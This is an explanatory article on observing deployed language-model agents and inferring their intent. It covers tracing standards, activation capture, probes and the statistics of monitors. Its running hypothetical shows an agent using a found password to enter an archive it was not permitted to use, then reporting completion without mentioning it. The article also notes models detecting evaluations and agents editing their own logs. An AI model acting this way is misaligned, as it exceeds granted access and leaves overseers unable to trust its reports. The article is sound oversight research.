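# Runtime observability and intent legibility tools for deployed large language models

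## What it means to observe a running language model and read its intent

Runtime observability means recording and analysing what a language model system does while it runs. Intent legibility is how accurately the system's operator can tell what the system is working toward. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does. Observability doesn't guarantee legibility, because even a complete record of a run may not show what the system was working toward.

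Testing a model before release doesn't remove the need to observe it and read its intent once it is running. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. A model can behave differently on two runs with the same input. Test environments leave out most of what real users do. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The review, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, also found that the field hasn't yet settled on its methods or even its vocabulary.

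### The agent loop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools in a loop to carry out a task. The operator who runs the agent may not be the developer, the company that trained the model. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code. An agent's model chooses the next step itself, so nobody can list the steps in advance.

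*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

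An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of everything it reads, writes and does in one run. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) represents a trajectory as a list of pairs, τ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)), where each a is an action and each o is the observation the environment returned. The agent chooses each new action based on the task and all the pairs so far. A fuller record would add the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts.

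### Monitoring and observability

Software engineers used the terms "monitoring" and "observability" before language models arrived. *Monitoring and observability*, guidance from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, ties monitoring to metrics and logs that someone chose in advance, so monitoring catches the faults that somebody expected. Observability is the ability to explore patterns that nobody defined beforehand. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a widely used tracing framework, describes it as a way to ask why something is happening without knowing a system's inner workings.

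In systems that use agents, expected faults make up a smaller share of the total. A web service that returns status code 200 ("OK") usually counts as healthy, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that the same code is no evidence that an agent did the right thing. It also notes that agent faults tend to surface late, as when an outdated memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. An operator who kept only the error message from step 18 would have little chance of finding the cause.

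AI safety researchers use "monitor" more narrowly, for a program, often another language model, that reads a run and scores it for a property such as deception or leaving the permitted scope. Using a language model as the monitor blurs the engineers' distinction a little, because a model told to look broadly for trouble may flag a fault that nobody had listed.

### One run, seen four ways

In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent reconcile the 41 supplier invoices for March against its bank payments. The statement from one supplier, Harlow, is missing from the folder. The agent searches the shared drive and finds nothing. It then opens the settings file of an old script, finds a login for the procurement archive, and uses it to search the archive, which the operator never meant it to enter. It finds the statement there, downloads it, and finishes the job.

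The operator could look at this run in four ways, and the most familiar is a record of the actions:

```
09:14:02  read_folder  invoices/march       41 files
09:14:40  read_file    harlow_statement     not found
09:15:11  search       shared drive         0 results
09:15:38  read_file    old_sync/settings    ok
09:16:05  login        procurement archive  200
09:16:09  download     harlow_statement     ok
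```

*Agent System Operations* (2026) prints similar lines from an agent that handles a refund, each with a time, a component name and a message. Tracing tools store the same facts in a more structured form, with one record (a span) for each step and one trace for the whole run. An operator can work out what happened from the invoice log, and can guess where the login came from based on the order of the lines. The log doesn't record why the agent did any of it, and it shows the login as just another success.

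The chain of thought might supply the reason. Just before 09:16 the model may have written that the statement wasn't on the drive, that the old script had a login for the archive, and that the archive probably held a copy. An operator who read this would learn what the login was for. But in the exchange Bolin documents, the client program receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, so an operator who isn't also the developer may see only the summary. Written reasoning also doesn't always match what drove the behaviour.

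A third view is of the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a particular property from them. Suppose the operator has a probe for "acting without permission", and its score stays near 0.1 for most of the run, then jumps to 0.9 as the model composes the login request. The operator now knows where to look, but has no explanation in words. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) sorts monitoring tools into five layers, from model internals down to hardware, and notes that the top layer requires access to the model's inner workings. A company that rents a closed model normally doesn't have that access.

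The agent also gives its own account, since every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user. Here it might be "I have reconciled all 41 invoices for March," which is true but leaves out the archive. The operator could ask a follow-up question. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind observe that asking a model whether it just lied works very well on many models that researchers have trained to lie, because those models make little effort to hide it. They don't expect this to hold for more capable systems.

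### Intent, and three routes to it

Intent here means the outcome a system's sequence of actions is directed at, insofar as it helps predict what the system does next. Prediction matters in the invoice run because the log at 09:16:09 fits both an agent looking for one missing statement and an agent collecting whatever procurement data it can reach. The first would go back to the invoices next, while the second would keep downloading.

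Legibility is how accurately an operator can infer a model's intent from what a tool shows. The term comes from robotics, where it has a stricter meaning that includes how quickly the intent becomes clear. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes legible motion as motion that shows which of several possible goals the robot has. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard measure: the probability an observer would assign to the true goal, averaged over the movement, with extra weight on the early part. For example, when a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, a straight path is efficient but could end at either cup for most of the way. A path that curves out early is longer but reveals the goal sooner. An agent optimised only to finish tasks has no particular reason to take the curved path. *Explicability?*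 (2018), a survey of this literature, adds a warning that also applies to language models: an agent can behave as an observer expects, and reach the expected goal, while doing something else.

An operator can learn about intent in three ways. **Declared** intent is what a person or the system itself states beforehand. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool that the model uses to write and update a plan. In the invoice case, the plan might list three steps, none involving the archive, and the difference between the plan and the log would then be a useful signal. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes software that would formally record stated goals and watch for conflicts between them, but it mostly leaves comparing declared and actual behaviour to later work.

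Inferred intent is what an observer works out from actions or written reasoning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for it. Suppose some other action were certain to produce the same outcome. If that would make the other action just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect.

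The operator can run this test on the invoice agent by putting the Harlow statement in the folder and repeating the task on a copy of the systems, several times because outputs vary. If the agent stops visiting the archive, the missing statement was the reason for the visit. If it still logs in, the operator needs another explanation. The login was also intended under this definition, since the agent used it as a means to the file. If the login had also thrown a colleague out of the archive, that would be a side effect.

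Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and got mostly sensible results. When a user reported a possible heart attack, the model urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests that its aim had been to get the user to seek help. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or tipped the model from helpfulness toward caution. So the invoice operator should add the missing file without writing "you don't need the archive", which might change the behaviour for a different reason.

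*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions needed to identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The observer must see everything and be free to redesign the environment, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new settings. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

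**Decoded** intent is what a tool reads from the activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Sisodia's claim that internal monitoring gives the most faithful signal of any layer seems too confident for intent, because researchers have to train a probe and check it on examples with known answers. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label for strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. The labels have to come from behaviour or written reasoning, so many of the doubts about inferred intent also apply to decoded intent.

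### Do models have intentions at all?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" for routinely describing models as if they had beliefs, preferences and goals. One of its examples is a study in which models could tell, better than chance, whether a transcript came from a test. The study concluded that models often "know" when they are being evaluated, and the critique argues that this confuses a behaviour with a mental state.

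A common reply is that the attribution only has to be useful. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held in 1979 that ascribing intentions to a machine is legitimate when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Smith and colleagues draw a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This sense of intent is enough for the tools' purposes. An operator who wants to know if the invoice agent will log in to the archive again tomorrow doesn't need to know whether it has an inner life.

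Smith and colleagues do accept, however, that goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. An observer can safely assume that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and can work out its beliefs from there. A model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and its beliefs shift easily with the prompt. Perhaps the invoice agent had no aim that led to the archive and simply picked up a habit, in training, of trying any login it comes across. In that single run, a habit and a plan would produce the same log. In practice, an operator can test which it was by putting the Harlow statement in the folder and leaving the settings file in view, because only the habit would still produce the login.

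### How to score a monitor

Suppose the operator checks 1,000 past runs by hand and finds that the agent left its permitted scope in 20 of them. A monitor checking the same runs flags 16 of the 20 bad ones, a true-positive rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, is 16 out of 65, or about a quarter. Reviewers notice precision most, and it falls as bad runs get rarer even if the monitor stays the same. When too many alerts lead nowhere, the team starts to miss the ones that matter, which DORA calls alarm fatigue.

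Most monitors give each run a score and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers like it because they don't have to choose a threshold. It can mislead operators, though, because two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the low false-positive rates a busy team can handle.

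All four measures also depend on someone knowing which runs were bad. This is fairly easy in the invoice case, because the company can look up whether the agent had permission to use the archive. It is much harder to know whether a run involved deception.

### Kinds of evidence

Technical specifications define what a tool records. Theory sets limits on what any monitor can achieve, provided its assumptions hold. In controlled experiments, researchers usually know which runs were bad, so they can measure error rates and test causes, though on cases they built themselves. Observing deployed systems is more realistic, but researchers are less often certain which runs were bad. Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, but not how common those failures are. Studies of human overseers examine whether people notice what the tools display and act on it in time.

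## Technical specifications: what tracing tools record

The invoice log in the previous section was a plain list of lines. Tracing tools can store the same run as linked records, so an operator can see which model call led to which action or compare the run with thousands of others. The specifications for these records reliably show what a tool can capture, but not whether anyone could read an agent's intent from the captured data.

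### How a run becomes a trace

Tracing starts with instrumentation, extra code that records selected events as the program runs. Some agent frameworks include this code, while others depend on a separate tool. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes this situation as fragmented.

Tracing tools commonly record what an agent does by wrapping its functions. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sets out such a wrapper line by line. The wrapper replaces one of the agent's functions, such as the one that runs tools. When the agent calls the function, the wrapper records the time and a summary of the inputs, runs the original function, and then records how long it took and a summary of the result. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would have without the wrapper.

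Each wrapped step becomes a span. A span stores its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by every span in the run, and the identifier of its parent, the span that was open when it began. These parent links organize the spans into a tree. If a tool runs on another machine, the agent's request must include the trace identifier. Otherwise the remote work appears as a separate trace with no link to the run.

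The program then exports the finished spans, usually in batches so that the agent doesn't have to wait. The spans often pass through a collector, a separate program that can filter or redact them, before reaching a database. The operator can query the database, for example to find every run in March that included a login.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

An operator can compare traces from different tools only if the tools use the same names for the data they record. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are an agreed set of these names and their meanings. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the set to agents.

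Every span records the name of its operation. `chat`, `generate_content` and `text_completion` are calls to a model. `embeddings` turns text into lists of numbers, often for search, and `retrieval` looks up documents. `create_agent` sets up an agent, `invoke_agent` runs it, and `execute_tool` makes a single tool call.

A span for a model call must also name the provider. It must give the requested model and the conversation's identifier if the tool has them, and the type of error if the call failed. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the request settings, the model that answered and the reason it stopped.

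Busy systems often keep only a sample of their spans, and the tool may have to decide whether to keep a span as soon as it begins. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model, and server address and port as the important attributes for this decision. None of them indicates that an agent is about to misuse a login. A collector can instead wait until the run has finished and keep every trace that contains an unusual tool call, but it has to hold all the spans in memory until then.

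The conventions still have "Development" status, so the names can change, and they have changed often. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, and version 1.41 added counts of reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August, and Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mentions no stable release in its monthly summaries up to October.

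OpenTelemetry asks existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. An operator who searches for `gen_ai.provider.name` could therefore miss every run from an older tool without seeing an error message.

### The invoice run as a trace

OpenTelemetry treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, and advises tools not to capture them by default. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional too. Under the default settings, the part of the invoice run around the login might look like this:

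```
span  parent  start     name                      recorded
01    none    09:14:00  invoke_agent reconciler   conversation c-318
02    01      09:15:13  chat model-x              18,204 tokens in, 96 out
03    01      09:15:38  execute_tool read_file    no error
04    01      09:15:39  chat model-x              18,655 tokens in, 412 out
05    01      09:16:05  execute_tool login        no error
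06    05      09:16:05  POST                      procurement archive, 200
07    01      09:16:06  chat model-x              19,102 tokens in, 71 out
08    01      09:16:09  execute_tool download     no error
```

This trace is more structured than the earlier log but shows less of what the agent did. The spans for `read_file` and `login` don't identify the file or the system, because those details are in the arguments, which these spans omit. The archive appears only in span 06, which comes from separate instrumentation of the program's web requests. Without that span, the operator could tell only that the agent read a file, logged in to a system and downloaded something.

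The trace records almost nothing about why the model acted as it did. The model wrote far more in span 04 than in the calls around it, which suggests that it worked something out just before the login, but the token count doesn't show what. If the operator opts in to recording content, span 03 will name the old script's settings file and span 04 will include whatever text the model returned. That text may give a reason, but many models return only a tool request at this point, sometimes with a short summary of their reasoning. A full standard trace therefore records what happened well, but it includes the reason only if the model wrote it down and the provider passed it on.

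Operators can store and view traces on many platforms. Langfuse and Arize Phoenix publish their source code and specialise in language models, while Jaeger and Grafana Tempo are open tools for traces from any software. LangSmith, Datadog and Honeycomb sell commercial services. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* tells customers to instrument their agents with the OpenTelemetry conventions and then explore each session on a timeline. Some tools use the conventions' names but not their message structure, so an operator should check a few raw spans before relying on a dashboard.

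### Recording reasoning alongside actions

AgentTrace, the framework by AlSayyad and colleagues, puts three kinds of record into one schema. Operational records cover the agent's function calls and how long they took. Cognitive records cover prompts, model outputs and any written reasoning. Contextual records cover interactions with external systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. All three share an outer structure that includes a timestamp and the trace and span identifiers. For the invoice run, one query could return the login, the reasoning just before it and the request to the archive.

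AgentTrace creates cognitive records with a simple text search of the model's output. It looks for a marked-off block of reasoning, or for labelled fields such as "plan" or "reflection", and saves what it finds. If the provider hides the reasoning, the search finds nothing. The AgentTrace paper also requires each record to be faithful to the agent's internal behaviour. A logger can't meet this requirement because, although it can copy the written reasoning exactly, it can't check whether that reasoning drove the action.

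The AgentTrace paper claims "minimal overhead" because a successful call usually produces only two events and the export runs in the background. That is a reasonable expectation, but the paper only describes a design. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much overhead AgentTrace adds or whether it helps operators diagnose failures.

### Linking prompts to operating-system events

Wrappers can miss much of what happens when an agent runs a command. Suppose the invoice agent had run the old script, and the script had opened its own settings file and logged in to the archive. A wrapper around the agent's tools would record the command that ran the script, but not the file access or the login.

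*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes the agent from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system) when a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file or sending data over the network. This requires no changes to the agent's code and no support from its framework. AgentSight then matches the agent's exchanges with the model to the system events that followed from them, a link Zheng and colleagues describe as causal.

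AlSayyad and colleagues object that this kind of tracing establishes only a limited causal link between what an agent infers and what the system executes. The objection seems right about intent, but less so about actions. Operating-system records can show that the agent's command started the script and that the script opened the settings file, but not which of the model's considerations led it to run the command. If several model calls came shortly before the command, even which prompt led to it may be uncertain.

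OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on 30 October 2026. The tool can record calls to generative models, but OpenTelemetry warns that it can't automatically derive business events or application-specific attributes. In the invoice run, the kernel handles the agent's connection to the archive, but the agent's lack of permission to make it is a business fact that someone has to supply before any program can raise an alert.

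### Capturing activations during inference

Neither AgentTrace nor AgentSight records activations. These are hard to record because a model produces huge quantities of them on a graphics processor (GPU), and simple tools pause the model while they copy them to ordinary memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library designed to avoid this pause. The user inserts hooks at chosen places in the model. Each hook copies the activations into a reserved buffer on the same GPU, and the model continues running. A separate process then moves the data to ordinary memory, labels it with the request and tokens it belongs to, and sends it to a database.

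Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on three open models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using one Nvidia H100 GPU and requests from two collections of chatbot conversations. With seven hooks in every layer, jobs took 0.4% to 6.8% longer than without capture, and 3.6% longer on average. The hooks built into PyTorch, the standard software for such models, slowed the same jobs by 34.0% to 59.8%. In simulated live use, with requests arriving at random, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time the model took per token at rates of up to 16 requests a second.

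These low figures depend on how much the operator captures. When the hooks produce data faster than the link between GPU and main memory can carry it, the buffer fills and the model has to wait. Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 hooks in a test that only processed prompts, the stage that produces activations fastest, and measured an overhead of 575% to 726%, which means a job takes roughly seven to eight times as long.

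An operator can switch off some hooks or let DMI-Lib skip some requests when the buffer is under pressure. In one test, skipping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. Skipping is reasonable for performance research but riskier for safety monitoring, because a probe can't check a request whose activations weren't saved, and the skipping happens at the busiest times. DMI-Lib can prioritize requests that match a pattern, which helps if the operator knows beforehand which ones matter.

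Capture can also change the model's output very slightly. On a small model, Yu and colleagues found that the output was identical bit for bit at most of the hook positions they checked. It differed at two positions inside the attention mechanism, because the hook interfered with how the software combines and rounds calculations. An operator who reruns a suspicious case with extra hooks may therefore not get exactly the same output.

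In the invoice case, DMI-Lib could save the activations the model produced while composing the login request, but the operator would still need a probe to interpret them.

### Adding a declared purpose

A trace would be easier to judge if it also recorded the purpose of the run, but the standard conventions barely cover this. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list includes a free-text description of the agent, such as "Helps with math problems". The application supplies this description, which stays the same from run to run.

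A recorded plan is more specific. Codex, the coding agent from the previous section, updates its plan through a tool call, so a tracing tool can save each version with a timestamp. Suppose the invoice agent had added "search the procurement archive" to its plan at 09:15:50. The operator would have known about the planned search 15 seconds before the login, long enough for a program to pause the run.

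Comparing a plan with the actions often needs judgement. For example, it is debatable whether a plan that says "find the missing statement" covers a visit to the archive. The agent also writes the plan, so it could leave out a step it was trying to hide.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies instead on a mandate, a digitally signed record in which the user approves what the agent may buy and on what terms. A mandate might allow the agent to buy one printer for at most $200 before Friday. At checkout, the seller or the payment company can verify the signature, confirm that nobody has altered the terms since signing, and compare them with the purchase. A program can make this comparison exactly, because a price limit and a date need no interpretation. But if a seller's web page had manipulated the agent into choosing a poor printer at $199, the purchase would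 still pass every check.

The invoice operator could borrow the idea and sign a list of the systems the agent may use for this task. A program that checks requests against the list would block the request in span 06 before it reached the archive, whether the agent wanted one statement or was collecting procurement data. The operator would know that the request wasn't permitted, but not why the agent made it. For many operators, blocking the request is enough to prevent the harm. The list doesn't help if an agent pursues the wrong aim using only permitted systems.

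### Who can see what

All of these tools depend on access, and the parties involved in a run have very different amounts of it. The table describes a common arrangement, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers, the operator reaches it through an API (a programming interface), and an end user uses the operator's product.

| Part of the run | Developer | Operator using an API | End user |
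|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | All that pass through the API | All | Usually only their own messages and the replies |
| Tool calls and results | Only what passes through the API | All, if the operator instruments its tools | What the product displays |
| Operating-system events | Only on its own servers | On machines the operator controls | Only if the agent runs on the user's computer |
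| Chain of thought | Full text | Often a summary, or nothing | A summary at most, in many products |
| Activations | Yes, if the developer captures them | No | No |
| Final message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single party has all the information needed to interpret the invoice agent's login. The developer could read the full chain of thought behind it but cannot know that the archive was off limits unless the instructions said so. The operator knows this but may have only a summary of the reasoning. Another model may have written that summary, which can leave out the sentence that explains the login.

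Sisodia adds a method in which a developer trains a model to state well-calibrated confidence in its answers. It doesn't fit neatly into the table because any operator can read the stated confidence, but only someone who can change the model's training can make that confidence trustworthy.

An operator that downloads an open model can read the whole chain of thought and capture activations with a library like DMI-Lib. But it has to run the model on its own hardware and often has to accept a less capable one.

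### Redaction, retention and log integrity

An operator who turns on full recording will collect a lot of private data. In the invoice run, the log would include suppliers' bank details and, in the arguments of the login call, a working password. Anyone with access to the traces could then use that password to log in to the archive.

OpenTelemetry describes three options for handling content. By default, a tool records none. It can also store content directly on the spans, which suits test systems or databases that already comply with privacy rules. The third option is to store content separately and leave only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. An engineer looking for a slow tool call can then see the spans without having access to the content.

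OpenTelemetry lets the operator add a hook that can redact content before the tool records it. If the hook removes a password, any later copy on the span should lack it. The hook should run even for spans that the sampler discards, so an operator who uses it to upload content can't assume that sampling also limits how much private text is stored.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the operator deletes every password, nobody can tell later that the password used in the login at 09:16:05 came from the old script's settings file. The operator can instead replace each password with a code computed from it using a secret key. The same password always gives the same code, so an investigator can match the login to the file without learning the password. Activations need similar care because the model computes them from the same private text.

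Retention involves a similar conflict. Deleting content early reduces the damage from a leak, but agent faults often surface late, and by then only the spans may be left, without their content. An operator who stores content separately from spans can keep spans for a year, say, and content for a month, or longer for flagged runs. Legal logging duties may set a minimum retention period.

A log is also only useful if nobody has changed it, and agents have sometimes altered their own transcripts. AgentTrace's local files are append-only, meaning the program only adds lines, but an agent with access to the same disk can still edit them by other means. It is safer to send each record straight to a machine where the agent's account can add records but can't change or delete them.

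A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint of each record rᵢ also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If someone edits record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches, and repairing the chain would mean recomputing that fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, or delete the most recent records, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal that a record was false when the agent wrote it. The operator can detect such records by comparing the agent's log with operating-system events, which come from a different source.

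Missing records are harder to notice than altered ones. According to OpenTelemetry, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Many tracing tools let the agent keep running when recording fails, and AlSayyad and colleagues present this as a strength because a logging fault never interrupts the work. If an agent holds logins and can move money, an operator might prefer to pause the run until recording resumes.

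## Theory: what limits any monitor

Nobody can read every trace from a busy system, so operators leave most of the reading to monitors. Some limits on monitors follow from arithmetic, and others from how language models compute. Each limit rests on assumptions, some less well supported than others.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A short formula shows how steeply precision falls as bad runs get rarer. Let p be the share of runs that are bad (the base rate), t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags a share pt of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, which gives:

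precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an operator's agents complete 10 million runs a year and 100 of them are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs (t) and flags 0.1% of harmless ones (f) would look excellent in most tests. Here, though, it would flag 90 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged runs, on average, for each bad one found.

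Catching every bad run would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 8.3%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems. For half of the flags in the example to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000. The operator would need several hundred thousand runs known to be harmless to check that it had fallen that far.

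Published precision figures can therefore mislead an operator whose base rate is different. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. This is the rate of malicious user requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and reaches 70% precision. A monitor that misses 25% could just meet this standard with f = 2.8%. If only one run in 100,000 were bad, the same monitor would raise about 3,700 false alarms for every bad run it caught.

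A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. Suppose acting on a correct flag gains G and acting on a false one loses L. Acting on flags produces a net gain on average when precision is above L / (G + L), the break-even precision. If reading a run costs $20 and catching a bad one saves $5,000, then G is $4,980, L is $20, and the break-even precision is 0.4%. The monitor with 0.9% precision would therefore be worth using if the operator could find enough people to read 10,000 runs.

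Automatic intervention can need much higher precision, because a false alarm may break a run that was going well. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the intervention inserted a tag expressing doubt into a model's reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at least 56.0% of the flags had to be right for the tag to do more good than harm, or 58.9% in a mode that pushed the model to rethink.

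### Adding a second monitor

A cascade raises precision by sending the runs that a cheap monitor flags to a second, more expensive one. Suppose the second monitor has t = 95% and f = 1%. It keeps about 86 of the 90 bad runs and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises to about 46%, and the reviewer has about 185 runs to read instead of 10,090. The cascade catches slightly fewer bad runs than the first monitor alone, because the second drops a few. It also cannot recover the ten that the first missed.

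The 46% figure assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which often isn't true. The harmless runs that reach the expensive monitor have already been flagged by the cheap one, and the same feature may trigger both monitors, such as an agent's permitted use of a shared login. If the expensive monitor wrongly flags 10% of these harmless runs instead of 1%, precision falls to about 8%. An operator should therefore measure the expensive monitor's false-positive rate on runs that the cheap one has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

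Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes matter when several models vote on the same item. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With k = 9 and φ̄ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that number above 2.6.

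The panel got 72.0% of the items right. Its best single member got 71.8%, and a simulated panel whose models erred independently got roughly 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Judging pairs of sentences is very different from reading agent runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but Kohli found 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes on three other datasets too.

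A cheap and an expensive monitor from the same developer may be an especially weak combination. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors correlate more strongly when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when they are individually accurate. Buying monitors from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how errors overlap instead of inferring independence from names or providers. Comparing the monitors' answers won't reveal an error they all share, so the operator needs some cases whose correct answers come from another source.

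### Cost and delay

The expected cost of a two-stage cascade per run is

C = c₁ + q c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and q the share of runs that the cheap one flags. Suppose the cheap monitor costs $0.001 per run and the expensive one $0.10. In the example q is about 0.1%, so checking 10 million runs costs about $11,000, compared with $1 million for running the expensive monitor on everything.

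To catch more bad runs, the operator can lower the cheap monitor's threshold. If it then flags 5% of runs, the formula shows the total cost rising to $60,000. The extra cost may be worthwhile, because a bad run that the cheap monitor misses never reaches the rest of the cascade. The section on internal activations covers experiments that measured costs with probes as the cheap stage.

Time to respond is harder to get. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions during a 30-minute review. In the invoice run, the download came four seconds after the login, so alerting a person at login would have helped with the investigation but not with preventing the download.

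The operator could pause a flagged run until someone has reviewed it. If each pause lasts 30 minutes, pausing every run that the cheap monitor flags would add about 5,000 hours of waiting a year, while pausing only the runs that both monitors flag would add about 93. An automatic check before each action avoids waiting for a person but slows every run. A two-second check would stretch a five-second cycle to seven, so it makes sense to save such checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

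### One set of actions, several intents

A fast, accurate monitor of actions may still be unable to tell what an agent is working toward. This is the identification problem: the same actions can fit several intents. Bayes' rule shows what the operator can learn from actions x about two possible intents, A and B:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Let A be "find the missing Harlow statement" and B be "collect procurement data". Suppose the operator initially thinks A is 99 times as likely as B. If the six logged actions are equally likely under both intents, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Recording the same six actions in finer detail doesn't change the odds unless some detail is more likely under one intent than the other.

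A new action might help distinguish A from B. Suppose the agent downloads an unrelated contract, which has a probability of 1% under A and 80% under B. The odds in favor of A fall from 99:1 to about 1.2:1. This one action shifts the odds more than all the earlier logging did, but the operator is still unsure because B was so unlikely at the start.

*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) measures how long such uncertainty can last using "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. For the invoice agent and these two intents, that number is at least six. A more capable monitor can't remove this uncertainty by analyzing the same steps more closely. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to judge which arrangement of blocks an agent was aiming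 for after observing it pick up one block. The model sensibly gave every candidate the same likelihood.

Watching an agent in more environments can help an observer infer its goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many goals can explain one pattern of behaviour in one environment. For example, any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to everything. The paper rules out some of these goals by letting the observer choose several environments, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its goal.

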